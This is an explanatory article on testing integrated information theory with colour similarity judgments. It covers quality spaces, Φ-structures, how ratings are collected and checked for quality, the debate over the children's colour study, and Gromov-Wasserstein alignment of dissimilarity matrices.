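# Using similarity judgments to test theories of what experience is like: qualia structure research and integrated information theory

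## What is being tested and what a test requires

In qualia structure research, a branch of consciousness science, researchers show people pairs of colours, or play them pairs of sounds, ask how alike the two experiences are, and build a map from these similarity judgments. Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed over about two decades. According to IIT, what an experience is like is identical to a structure of causes and effects inside the system that has the experience. Several researchers now want to use data on how similar colours look to test whether IIT is right about what red is like.

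Red looks more like orange than like blue. If IIT, applied to the brain of someone looking at these colours, implied that red should look more like blue, some part of the theory would have to change. But IIT describes only one experience at a time, so researchers have to derive a prediction about how two experiences compare from its descriptions of each.

### Qualia and quality spaces

A quale (plural qualia) is what some part of an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the redness of seeing red. A narrow quale is a quality that introspection cannot break into parts, like a hue or the timbre of a flute, whereas a face or a whole scene is a broad one. Similarity judgments suit narrow qualia best. Two faces may be alike in size, colour or mood, and a person giving a single rating has to weigh these against each other, which is much less of a problem when comparing two hues.

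Philosophers were arranging qualities by similarity long before the current experiments. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) defined a quality space as an ordering of one sense's qualities in which distance represents relative similarity. In an ordering of hues, for example, orange lies between red and yellow. Clark distinguished the qualities in the space from the lights or surfaces that present them. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same orange, so no fact about wavelengths determines orange's place between red and yellow.

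People with normal colour vision also differ over particular stimuli. When experimenters ask them to pick the greenish chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each person reliably picks the same chip, but the chip varies from person to person. They still share a pattern, because each person sees some chip as pure green, and pure green has the same neighbouring colours for all of them. Clark concluded that a definition of a colour quality can mention only its similarities to other qualities, never a stimulus.

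Clark then went further and argued that all the facts that make an experience an experience of orange are facts about relations. Seeing orange seems to involve a quality that orange has all by itself, but he held that this is an illusion. He compared it with weight. A sack of groceries seems to have its weight all by itself, but it would become lighter if someone removed the Earth's core.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, agrees that a quality's location among the others fixes which quality it is, but he objects to the usual way of finding that location, which relies on introspective judgments of similarity. He considers these judgments impressionistic and thinks an experimenter has almost no independent check on them. He would build the space from just noticeable differences, the smallest physical differences between stimuli that a person can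 reliably detect. Such a space would be easier to verify, but on Rosenthal's own account people can discriminate stimuli without being conscious of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test a theory of consciousness. He thinks an account of how things consciously appear can be built on the discrimination data. A defender of IIT could reject this and reply that such data measure what people can tell apart and leave open what their experiences are like.

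### The qualia structure programme

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues have built an experimental programme around the quality space. They study what they call a qualia structure, the pattern of relations, usually judged similarities, among a set of experiences. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*. Participants rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, and the researchers store the ratings in a dissimilarity matrix, a table showing how different the items in each pair are. They can then draw the matrix as a map or treat it as a more abstract structure. The abstract option exists because ratings do not always behave like distances. On a map, the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but people's ratings of colours, faces and objects sometimes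 break this rule.

The programme's modest aim is to supply facts about experience that any theory of consciousness must fit. Its more ambitious aim is to link qualia structures to brain structures by maps that preserve relations. For example, if people judge red closer to orange than to blue, the brain activity underlying red should be closer to the activity for orange than to that for blue. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues present this as an improvement on the older search for neural correlates of consciousness, which pairs an experience with a pattern of brain activity but leaves open why that pattern goes with that experience rather than another.

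Qualia structure research is not a theory of consciousness, and its proponents do not present it as one. They are not opponents of IIT either, since one of them, Oizumi, was lead author on the 2014 version of the theory.

IIT is a practical choice for this kind of test because most theories of consciousness make no prediction about whether, for example, red resembles orange. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) counts at least 39 theories, most of which address a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person consciously perceives a stimulus. As far as Kleiner knows, only two define a space or structure of experience: IIT and the much less well-known Expected Float Entropy Minimisation. Kleiner wrote that neither had yet been connected to the spaces that psychologists have measured, apart from a first step by IIT's proponents on the experience of space.

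### What IIT claims

Tononi and his colleagues begin with features they think every conceivable experience has, such as being a unified whole and having parts that stand in relations. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have corresponding features. By "physical" they mean only that something can affect other things and be affected by them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the current mathematical version, but readers can follow its main steps without the mathematics.

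The analysis starts with a set of units. A unit is something an investigator can observe and manipulate, such as a neuron, and it can be in different states, such as on and off. The investigator also needs a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state the units could be set to. From this table, one can work out which set of units has causal power over itself that is more irreducible than that of any overlapping set. That set is the substrate, the physical units whose causal powers IIT identifies with an experience. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the later steps with a substrate of two units, A and B, when A is off and B is on.

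The next step is to identify the system's distinctions. A distinction is the cause and effect specified by a subset of units. For each subset (A alone, B alone, and the pair), one finds the earlier state of the units that its present state most strongly points back to, and the later state that it most strongly points forward to. The pair counts as a separate distinction only if its cause and effect do not reduce to what A and B specify separately. Here they do not, so the system has three distinctions.

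A relation is an overlap among the causes and effects of distinctions. In the example, the distinction belonging to A alone and the one belonging to the pair each have a cause and an effect, and all four include the condition that B is off. (B is on now, but the condition applies to the moments before and after.) Because all four include the same unit in the same state, a relation binds the two distinctions. If A's distinction had required B to be off and the pair's had required B to be on, they would not have overlapped at B.

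A substrate's Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi) consists of all the distinctions and relations that the substrate specifies in its current state. A Φ-fold is a part of a Φ-structure, and IIT's proponents take some Φ-folds to correspond to single contents of experience, such as a colour. The maximum size of a Φ-structure grows very quickly with the number of units in the substrate. Tononi and Boly's *Integrated Information Theory* (2025) gives upper limits of 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations for n on-off units. Two units allow at most 3 distinctions and 7 relations, while four units allow at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations.

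The final step is what IIT's proponents call the explanatory identity, the claim that a Φ-structure fully accounts for an experience. This is stronger than saying that the structure produces or accompanies the experience. If IIT is correct, every feature of how red looks corresponds to some arrangement of distinctions and relations, and nothing about redness is left to explain.

So far the proponents have worked out this claim mainly for the experience of space, the flow of time and, more tentatively, objects. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* that they chose these experiences because people can partly take them apart by introspection. Someone who attends to a region of the visual field can find smaller regions inside it, and can then ask whether the Φ-structure has parts that fit together in the same way. Nobody can do this with redness,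 which looks red all through. Similarity judgments are easiest to collect for narrow qualia such as redness, but Tononi and Boly acknowledge that IIT's research programme has not yet attempted an account of them. They suggest that small, tightly connected groups of colour-selective neurons would be the place to look.

### Two kinds of structure

Clark and Tononi would agree that red is more like orange than like blue, but Clark thinks such resemblances make red the quality it is. Tononi and Boly instead hold that a hue "feels how it feels intrinsically or absolutely" because of its own internal structure, and that its resemblances to other hues follow from that structure.

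The disagreement reflects two meanings of "the structure of experience". Similarity judgments measure between-experience structure, which is how one experience is related to others. IIT is meant to explain within-experience structure, which consists of the parts of a single experience and how they are bound together. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, call the qualia structure approach "extrinsic" and the IIT approach "intrinsic". Lee-Youngzie and colleagues make much the same distinction with the terms "inter-phenomenal" and "intra-phenomenal", and place IIT in the intra-phenomenal group. The first pair of labels can mislead, because IIT's proponents also work from the outside when they calculate a Φ-structure, as any scientist must; "intrinsic" refers to the kind of structure they are trying to capture.

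Each side argues that the other's structure is not enough. Hendren and colleagues, who include Tononi, appeal to the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection. If we know only that relations of a certain pattern hold among some things, almost any collection with enough members will fit the description, and we have not captured what makes red red. Clark discusses a related point from the philosophers Paul Boghossian and David Velleman. A person looking at a red patch does not see in it that yellower or bluer shades exist, so there must be something about the red itself on which to base a comparison. Clark answers that the person's sensory state has definite values of hue, saturation and lightness, which give the colour its place without the person having to perceive them as coordinates. That seems a fair answer, but it raises the question of what the sensory state is like inside.

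Lee-Youngzie and colleagues argue that describing an experience's parts and their arrangement may give its form but leave out what its colours feel like. They add that existing models of the structure within an experience are largely theoretical and lack a direct connection to data on experience. Similarity judgments could provide that connection.

### The bridge between them

A test of IIT therefore needs a way to derive between-experience structure from within-experience structure. If we had the internal structure of each colour experience and a rule for comparing two structures, the similarities among colours would follow. We could not work backwards from the similarities alone, because many different internal structures could in principle produce the same ones. Similarly, a table of distances between towns does not tell us how the streets of any town are laid out.

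IIT's proponents have committed themselves to such a bridge. Tononi and Boly write that similarities between contents within an experience should be accounted for by similarities between the corresponding Φ-folds, and similarities between whole experiences by similarities between the corresponding Φ-structures. Colour experiments can involve either kind of comparison. A participant who sees two patches side by side compares two contents of one experience, whereas a participant who sees them one after the other compares a present experience with a remembered one. Researchers generally treat both kinds of rating as evidence about the same qualia structure.

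The test still lacks a rule for comparing Φ-structures. The 2014 version of IIT included a distance between causal structures. The 2023 version replaced the underlying measure, and Hendren and colleagues concede that the new one does not automatically provide a principled way to say how similar two Φ-structures are. Until someone supplies such a rule, "similar Φ-folds" has no definite meaning, and a theorist could rescue a failed prediction by picking another measure.

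Even with a good measure, a match would be weaker evidence than a clear mismatch, because other internal structures might predict the same similarities. A clear mismatch would be a problem for the theory or for one of the assumptions behind the prediction.

### The steps of a complete test

No one has yet taken IIT through a complete test of this kind for colour. It would consist of six steps.

1. **Collect judgments.** People rate how similar pairs of experiences are, and the researchers enter the ratings in a dissimilarity matrix.
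2. **Align them.** The researchers compare the matrices of different people or groups, to see whether there is a common structure for a theory to predict. A supervised comparison assumes from the outset which item in one matrix corresponds to which in the other, for example that one person's red goes with another's. An unsupervised alignment, usually by a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, finds the correspondence from the internal distances alone.
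3. **Obtain a structure from the substrate.** For IIT, this means a model of how the relevant neurons affect one another. Recordings of brain activity are much easier to get and can serve as a stand-in, but the explanatory identity concerns causal powers, and two systems could show the same activity while differing in those.
4. **Derive the theory's predicted similarities.** From the model, the researchers calculate a Φ-fold for each colour, measure the distances between the Φ-folds, and so fill in a second dissimilarity matrix. Hendren and colleagues also propose using people's judgments as a guide in the search for the right causal structure. This may be a sensible way to develop the theory, but judgments that have done that job cannot also serve as an independent test of it.
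5. **Compare.** The researchers check the predicted matrix against the one that people's judgments produced.
6. **Judge the result.** Someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the data, how large a mismatch would count against IIT, and when the fault would more likely lie with the model of the neurons or the choice of distance measure.

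## Collecting similarity judgments and checking their quality

If people's similarity ratings contradicted a prediction of IIT, the theory's defenders would first ask how good the ratings were. A rating depends on how the colours look to the person, but also on their screen, their attention and how they tend to use the response scale.

### The stimuli and the question

Nine colours make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 different pairs, few enough for a young child to get through. But nine colours are far apart, so a theory could correctly predict that red is nearer to orange than to green and still get the details wrong. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) used 93 colours, which make 93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278 different pairs, or 4,371 with the 93 pairs in which a colour appears next to itself. In a lecture on the project, Tsuchiya (2025) put the total at more than 300,000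 trials.

The 93 colours differ in lightness and saturation as well as hue. This covers more of colour experience, but a person comparing a dark red with a pale orange has to weigh a difference in lightness against a difference in hue, and people may weigh them differently. Holding lightness fixed avoids this problem. *Context Binding in Visual Working Memory Is Reflected in Bilateral Event-Related Potentials* used a circle of 360 hues at a single lightness, and paired a randomly chosen starting hue with another at one of 14 fixed angles, from 0 to 180 degrees. This design is an efficient way to measure how similarity falls with angle, but it is less useful for testing a theory about particular hues, because averaging over the starting hues hides whether a 30-degree step looks bigger among the reds than among the greens.

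Rating pairs is only one way to ask about similarity. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review of methods in a neighbouring field, describes three others:

- **Odd one out.** Participants see a few items and pick the one that differs most from the rest.
- **Sorting.** Participants put items that seem alike into the same pile.
- **Arrangement.** Participants place many items on a surface at once, with similar ones close together.

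In an odd-one-out task, people see three colours at a time and pick the one least like the others, so they don't have to give numerical ratings. Someone who picks blue from red, orange and blue judges red and orange to be more alike than either is to blue, and a tendency to give high or low ratings can't affect that answer. There are 129,766 sets of three among 93 colours, however, so an experimenter can show only a sample and has to infer the rest. Sorting and arrangement are faster, but arranging colours on a flat surface limits the answers to two dimensions, and sorting them into piles records only whether two colours went together.

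These methods can produce different structures from the same stimuli because each records different information about them. A careful test of IIT would therefore collect judgments with at least two methods and judge the theory only on the features that the resulting structures share.

The number of points on the rating scale matters too. Kawakita and colleagues used an eight-point scale, from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most dissimilar). A four-point scale is easier to explain to a child, but with 36 pairs and only four values, many pairs that look different to the child will get the same number. Adding points helps only as long as people can use them consistently.

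### What the participant sees

In the 93-colour experiment, each trial began with a cross in the centre of the screen for 250 milliseconds. Two coloured circles then appeared on opposite sides of the centre for 250 milliseconds, on a grey background, and the participant chose a number. The researchers kept the display short because people look at colours for different lengths of time when there is no limit. They also varied the position of the circles from trial to trial so that one part of the retina would not adapt to a colour and change how the next one looked.

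Participants worked at home on their own computers. Two screens can show the same colour code as visibly different colours, and room lighting and brightness settings add to the difference. Using a matrix of relations helps somewhat, because a screen that makes everything slightly bluer shifts all the colours together and largely preserves the relations between them. But a screen can also make some colours more alike while leaving others unchanged. Much of this variation cancels out when researchers average over hundreds of people. When they compare two individuals, they could mistake the effect of an unusual screen for a difference in experience, and only a calibrated display would rule that out.

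The experiment also included people with colour blindness, who did a slightly different version of the task. Their scale ran from −4 to +4 with no zero, and the circles could appear in any two of four positions. Both scales have eight points and the change is probably harmless, but using an identical task would have ruled out the task itself as an explanation for any difference between the groups.

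### Pooling ratings across people

Nobody in this study rated all 4,371 pairs. Each person with typical colour vision received at most 162 pairs and rated each twice, in a session of about 40 minutes. At that pace, rating every pair would take about nine hours, or eighteen to rate each twice. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison between individuals would need more than 4,000 trials from each person, and they plan to collect them. For this study, they pooled the answers of each group of 128 people into one matrix. On average, fewer than five people in a group rated any given pair.

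A pooled matrix may describe no one in the group. Suppose half the members find purple close to blue (a rating of 1) and far from red (a rating of 5), while the other half find the reverse. The pooled matrix puts purple at 3 from both, so a theory that correctly predicted either half's ratings would not fit it. Pooling also combines answers by stimulus, as if each chip occupied the same place in everyone's structure. If a minority had a different structure, averaging would hide it.

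People differ in how they judge hues by more than their own inconsistency would explain. Emery, Volbrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamentally different representations of color and motion*, asked 46 people to describe 36 hues as percentages of red, green, blue and yellow, four times each. On average, answers varied 2.8 times as much between people as within one person's repeated answers. Someone who saw more red than average in one orange tended to do so for neighbouring oranges, but this did little to predict how they saw purple. Because the differences were local, stretching or rotating the group's colour map would not turn it into an individual's map.

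This limitation is serious for IIT because the theory identifies an experience with the causal structure of one particular brain. A group matrix can test whether the theory correctly describes the broad layout of colour experience. Testing whether it explains one person's colour experience would require a full set of ratings from that person and a causal model of their visual cortex.

### From ratings to a map

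Researchers fill in a dissimilarity matrix by averaging the ratings for each pair of colours and entering the result in that pair's cell. If high numbers mean "similar", they first reverse the scale. The diagonal cells, which pair each colour with itself, should hold the lowest dissimilarity. Researchers can check this by including identical pairs in the experiment, and any departure gives a rough idea of how much error to expect in the other cells.

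Multidimensional scaling, the traditional way to draw a map from such a table, looks for positions at which the distances between points fit the ratings as well as possible. In one simple version, the computer moves the points around until it has made the sum

Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

as small as it can, where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j in the table and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. If red and orange differ by 2, orange and yellow by 2, and red and yellow by 4, three points on a straight line fit exactly. If people give red and yellow a 6, no arrangement fits, because the direct route between two points cannot be longer than a detour through a third. The best compromise spreads the error, with distances of about 2.7, 2.7 and 5.3. The map then contains three numbers that nobody gave.

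Kawakita and colleagues used a related method called a learned embedding. They gave each of the 93 colours a position in a 20-dimensional space, adjusted the positions until they best explained the group's responses, and calculated the dissimilarity matrix from the distances between them. They reduced the space to three dimensions only to draw pictures. An embedding suits pooled data because every rating involving a colour helps to fix its position, so even a pair that few people rated gets a reasonable estimate. But the calculated distances obey the rules of geometry whether or not the original ratings did, so they can't confirm a theory's correct prediction that the ratings break those rules.

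### When order changes the answer

One such violation is the asymmetry of some similarity judgments. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, which proposes modelling experience with the mathematics of quantum theory, reviews experiments in which judgments changed with the order of the items. If people rate the difference between orange and red as 2 when orange comes first and 3 when red comes first, a map can show only one distance, such as 2.5. Modellers can add corrections to a map to produce asymmetry, but the paper calls these arguably ad hoc. It favours treating judging as something that can change the experience being judged.

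Measuring the effect of order requires many more judgments. With 93 colours, asking about every pair in both orders doubles the number of different pairs to 8,556. Kawakita and colleagues showed both colours at once, which removes the order in time but also makes it impossible to test whether that order matters. Tsuchiya tells his audiences that the structure of colour experience need not be a Euclidean space, the ordinary kind of space in which similarity maps place their points.

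The source of the asymmetry matters for IIT. When two colours are shown in sequence, people compare the second with a memory of the first, which may have faded or drifted towards a typical example of its kind. If this causes the asymmetry, averaging the two orders is a sensible way to remove it. If the asymmetry belongs to the experiences themselves, IIT needs a rule for comparing Φ-structures that can give different values in the two directions, because an ordinary distance is the same in both and could never match the data. Comparing sequential with simultaneous presentation of the same colours would help distinguish these explanations, since an effect of memory should shrink when both colours are in view.

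### Checking that people answer consistently

Online participants may be tired, distracted or clicking at random. Kawakita and colleagues therefore scattered catch trials through the session, in which participants saw no colours, only an instruction to click a particular number. They dropped anyone who scored below 77% on these trials. They also dropped anyone whose first and second sets of ratings correlated below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. Together with unfinished sessions, these rules removed 62 of the 488 people recruited from the general population, leaving 426.

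The colour-blind group lost far more people, with 257 remaining of the 548 who described themselves as colour blind. In addition to the other checks, the researchers showed them 28 plates with numbers hidden in coloured dots. Sixteen required typical colour vision, and anyone who read more than 80% of these was probably not red-green colour blind. The other twelve were legible without typical colour vision, so failing on them suggested that a person was faking. Participants were paid to take part, which may be one reason so many failed the checks.

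A cut-off of 0.5 is fairly lenient. If the errors in the two sets of judgments are independent, even a perfect theory's predictions would correlate on average at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with one set from a participant at the cut-off, and at about 0.82 with the average of both sets. Researchers need to know this ceiling before they decide that a prediction has failed. The main benefit of pooling judgments is that averaging over many people raises the ceiling.

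Consistency also doesn't show that people are answering the intended question. Someone who rated every pair by lightness alone, or by whether the two colours share a name, could still score close to 1. Nor does the correlation always reflect a change in how someone uses the scale, since adding one point to every answer in the second set leaves it unchanged.

### Colours at the edge of vision

Comparing two conditions within the same person avoids many of these problems, because the person brings the same habits to both. *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a long-running dispute. Most people feel that they see colour out to the edges of their view. Some scientists and philosophers doubt this, because the eye and brain mechanisms that support colour vision get worse away from the centre of gaze.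 They suspect that peripheral colour is partly an illusion created by memory and expectation.

The researchers compared the similarity relations among colours in central vision with those among the same colours in the periphery. They showed the colours for 250 milliseconds, which left almost no time to look directly at them. According to Kawakita and colleagues, the study showed that people can easily give reliable similarity judgments after so short a display. The study was a registered report. The journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they could not choose a measure based on the results.

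Patch size matters in such a comparison. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* notes that colour perception is worse in the periphery, where the retina has fewer cones (the cells that respond to colour), but that enlarging a stimulus restores at least basic colour perception surprisingly far out. An earlier experiment without similarity ratings gives some reason to expect a match between centre and periphery. In *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010) asked people to pick out hues such as pure yellow at the centre of gaze and 8 degrees away. Their choices at the two locations were much more alike than the difference in the eye's sensitivity would predict, so the visual system seems to compensate for that difference.

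A central matrix and a peripheral one could still match if all peripheral colours looked duller in the same proportion and people spread their ratings over the whole scale in both conditions. Pairs with one colour in each place are better for detecting this kind of shift, because participants compare a central red directly with a peripheral one.

The comparison provides a second prediction for testing IIT. The brain processes central and peripheral vision differently, so researchers would have to use IIT to derive each set of colour similarities from a somewhat different part of the cortex.

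### Children, noise and a four-point scale

A study of children best illustrates how ratings can mislead. Yusuke Moriguchi, Tsuchiya and other colleagues wanted to know whether young children experience colours as adults do. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?*, participants saw pairs drawn from nine colours and rated them on four points from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", using an interface that needs very little language. They were Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. Some took part online and others in person, on a computer or a touch screen, and this made little difference. Only about half of the three-year-olds tested both finished the touch-screen version and answered reliably.

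Moriguchi and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the colour structures of children and adults were very similar across ages and in both countries. They also found some gradual changes, in that older children's ratings correlated better with the adult average and the ratings of certain pairs rose or fell with age. They took these changes as signs that colour categories, and the distinction between warm and cool colours, were still developing.

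Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, showed that the age effects could arise without any change in how colours look. They simulated each child's data by picking an adult at random and replacing some of that adult's answers with random ones, from 20% for a three-year-old down to 5% for a twelve-year-old. They didn't replace answers for identical pairs. They then added further random variation to every rating, with more for younger ages. The simulated data reproduced both the rise with age in children's correlation with adults and the changes in particular pairs.

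Random error can shift the average rating at the end of a scale, because errors that would go past the end are cut off and can't cancel errors in the other direction. Suppose 1 means very dissimilar, 4 means very similar, and a child sees red and blue as very dissimilar. An upward error turns the 1 into a 2, but a downward error leaves it at 1 because the scale has no 0. The table below gives the average rating under two amounts of error. With small errors, a quarter of answers are one step too low, a quarter are one step too high and half are right. With large errors, answers are equally likely to be off by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 steps. Any answer that would fall beyond the end of the scale becomes a 1 or a 4.

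| Rating without error | Average with small errors | Average with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.4 |

If errors shrink as children grow up, the average rating for red and blue falls from 1.6 to 1.25 and then towards 1. On a graph, this looks like children learning to see red and blue as more different. Random answers have a similar effect. They average 2.5 if they are spread evenly over the four options. A pair otherwise rated 1 would therefore average 1.3 if 20% of its answers were random, but only about 1.08 if 5% were.

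In the table, even large errors leave the four averages in the right order and evenly spaced, only closer together. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the main finding, that children's colour structure resembles that of adults. Bosten and Franklin themselves assume an adult structure underneath the noise in their simulation. Moriguchi and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Their reply is titled "Children's color qualia structure is similar to adults'", according to Kyoto University's page on co-author Ryoichi Watanabe, and this similarity is the part of the original study that the two sides have least reason to dispute.

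Bosten and Franklin have the better case on the age effects. Their letter shows that noise alone could produce the effects, but not that it did, because they did not base the amounts they added on how consistently the children answered. Still, anyone who claims a change in experience has to rule out the simpler explanation first. Repeating every pair would let researchers measure each child's noise and simulate exactly that much. They could also look for changes that this kind of noise cannot cause. Errors equally likely in both directions pull averages towards the middle of the scale but never past it, so if young children gave red and blue an average of 3 and adults gave them 1, noise alone could not explain the gap.

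A longer scale would reduce the problem but not remove it, because even an eight-point scale has ends. Odd-one-out tasks have a similar problem, because a distracted child picks each of the three items about a third of the time, which makes all the colours look equally far apart. Anyone comparing groups whose judgments differ in noise, such as patients and healthy volunteers, faces the same risk.

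Bosten and Franklin also object that the approach is old, and that Moriguchi and his colleagues added mainly the word "qualia". Researchers have indeed applied multidimensional scaling to colour similarity for decades, in children as well as adults. *Developmental study of similarity judgments involving dimensions* (1977) reports that kindergarten and third-grade children judged the similarity of hues, sizes and shapes, and that scaling produced a well-fitting map more often for the older children. Noise might also explain that result, but the age differences were mostly confined to colour, and general inattention should have affected size and shape too. Bosten and Franklin add that other tasks for measuring colour appearance in children already exist, and that paired ratings are an odd choice for the youngest participants because their reliability was poor.

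Bosten and Franklin's remaining objection, which matters most for IIT, is that similarity tasks cannot isolate anything specific to qualia. The visual system represents colour at many stages, from the cones through the pathways leading out of the eye to areas across the cortex, and a change at any of them could alter the ratings. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system already account well for maps of colour similarity. A defender of the programme can answer that these early signals should predict judgments about colour experience because the experience depends on them. Even so, IIT gains little support from predicting that red is closer to orange than to blue if a simple model of the cones predicts the same. Researchers would need to compare the two sets of predictions and look at the pairs of colours on which they disagree.

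## Aligning two similarity structures without assuming which colour matches which

Once two people or groups have each produced a dissimilarity matrix, researchers can ask whether the two matrices have the same structure. If everyone's colours have the same arrangement, researchers can test IIT by checking one predicted matrix against everyone's judgments. Otherwise, they need a different prediction from IIT for each kind of person.

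### Comparing by label

Researchers usually compare two matrices with representational similarity analysis, a supervised comparison that neuroscientists apply to both judgments and brain recordings. They list the entries of both matrices in the same order, so that one person's red-orange distance is paired with the other's, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. A correlation near 1 means the two people mostly agree on which pairs of colours are very different.

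Listing the distances in this order means assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's. In a workshop version of their study, Kawakita and colleagues object that this rules out the possibility that my red is your blue.

A small example shows how the assumption can mislead. Two people look at the same three chips. The chips give the first person experiences A, B and C and the second person, in the same order, experiences X, Y and Z. The first person's distances are AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3. The second person's are XY = 3, YZ = 1 and XZ = 2. The correlation between (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) is −0.5, which suggests that their similarity structures have little in common. But each structure has one pair at distance 1, one at distance 2 and one at distance 3. The two structures are identical, and the chips occupy different places in them.

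The correlation can also be perfect when two people's experiences differ. Suppose the three experiences lie on a line at equal intervals, with distances of 1, 1 and 2, and the second person has the two end qualities swapped. The swap leaves the distances unchanged, so the correlation is still exactly 1. No method that uses only distances could detect the swap, but an unsupervised alignment would at least show that two matchings fit equally well.

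Pairing the entries of two matrices by stimulus is much safer when both matrices come from the same person. If researchers worked out a Φ-fold from the state of someone's visual cortex while that person looked at a red chip, they could justifiably compare it with that person's judgments about the chip. Pairing by stimulus is a problem between people because nobody knows in advance which of one person's colour experiences corresponds to which of another's.

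### The transport plan

Three colours have six possible matchings, so one can try them all. Nine colours have 362,880, and for 93 colours the number has 145 digits. Kawakita and colleagues therefore used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWOT), which replaces the exhaustive search with an optimisation that a computer can handle. Researchers in other fields had already used it, for example to align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary.

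The method is usually explained with piles of sand. Each colour in the first matrix starts with an equal pile, and each colour in the second must end up with a pile of that same size. A transport plan, written Γ (gamma), is a table whose entry Γᵢₖ is the amount of sand that moves from colour i in the first matrix to colour k in the second. With n colours, every row and every column must add up to 1/n, which stops the computer from sending every colour to the same destination. A pile can be split between several destinations, so the plan can represent uncertainty, for example by sending half of one person's orange to the other's orange and half to a neighbouring red.

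The best plan is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first matrix, D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the second, and the sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l. If the plan sends i to k and j to l, the distance between i and j should equal the distance between k and l, and the squared difference penalises any mismatch. Multiplying by Γᵢₖ and Γⱼₗ makes each penalty count only to the extent that the plan uses both pairings. With 93 colours the sum has almost 75 million terms. Its smallest possible value, which the researchers call the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, measures how much the two structures differ in shape. The formula doesn't include the distance between one person's red and another's blue, which nobody could measure.

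For each of the six matchings of the three chips, the table below lists the squared errors for the distances AB, BC and AC, their total, and the correlation that representational similarity analysis would give if it started from that matching.

| Matching | Squared errors | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–X, B–Y, C–Z | 4 + 1 + 1 | 6 | −0.5 |
| A–X, B–Z, C–Y | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 4 + 0 + 4 | 8 | −1 |
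| **A–Y, B–Z, C–X** | 0 + 0 + 0 | **0** | **1** |
| A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 | −0.5 |
| A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Only one matching has no error. In its plan, the entries for A–Y, B–Z and C–X are each 1/3 and the other six are zero. The formula counts each pair of colours twice, once in each order, and weights it by 1/9, so a total of 2 in the table corresponds to a score of 4/9. A plan that spread every pile evenly over all three destinations would score about 2.67, worse than the worst of the six matchings, which scores 16/9, or about 1.78.

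In the last two columns, the correlation rises whenever the total error falls. This is true of one-to-one matchings in general, because relabelling a matrix changes neither its average nor its spread. For such matchings, GWOT amounts to looking for the relabelling that would give representational similarity analysis its highest score. The conventional method calculates that score only for the relabelling that pairs colours by stimulus.

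### Why the computer has to start many times

A computer solves this problem by starting from some plan and improving it in small steps until no small step helps. It may then be stuck at a local minimum, a plan that is better than all similar plans but not the best overall.

Four colours on a line, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3.2, show how a search can get stuck on a wrong match. Matching this structure to an exact copy of itself in reverse order gives a total squared error of only 0.16, because the spacing is nearly the same from either end. Swapping the two end colours back raises the error to 4, swapping the two middle ones back instead raises it to 4.16, and every other single swap raises it too. Making both of the first two swaps together would bring the error to zero, but a computer that accepted only single swaps that reduce the error would never leave the reversed order.

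To help avoid poor local minima, Kawakita and colleagues ran each alignment 200 times from different random plans. They also added a term to the formula that favours plans that spread each colour's weight over more matches, which helps to avoid these minima and makes the calculation faster. The strength of this term varied from run to run. They kept the result with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance, calculated without the extra term.

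They did not choose the result in which the most colours matched. Doing so would have used knowledge of which colour was which, and a high score would then have meant much less. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) uses the same rule for picking a result when applying GWOT to emotional responses. It also adds histogram matching, which gives both matrices the same distribution of values before the alignment begins. This removes differences in how two groups use a rating scale, without needing to know which item is which. It would also remove a genuine difference of the same form, such as one group finding everything more alike than the other does.

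### The matching rate

The colour labels are used only after the alignment is finished, to score it. For each colour in the first group, the researchers find the largest entry in its row of the plan. If that entry belongs to the same colour in the second group, it counts as a match, and the matching rate is the percentage of colours that match. With 93 colours, guessing would get 1 in 93 right, or 1.1%, which Kawakita and colleagues confirmed by generating and scoring 10,000 random plans. They also calculated the rate under a less strict criterion, where a colour counts as matched if the right answer is among its three or five largest entries, which raises the chance level to 3.2% or 5.4%.

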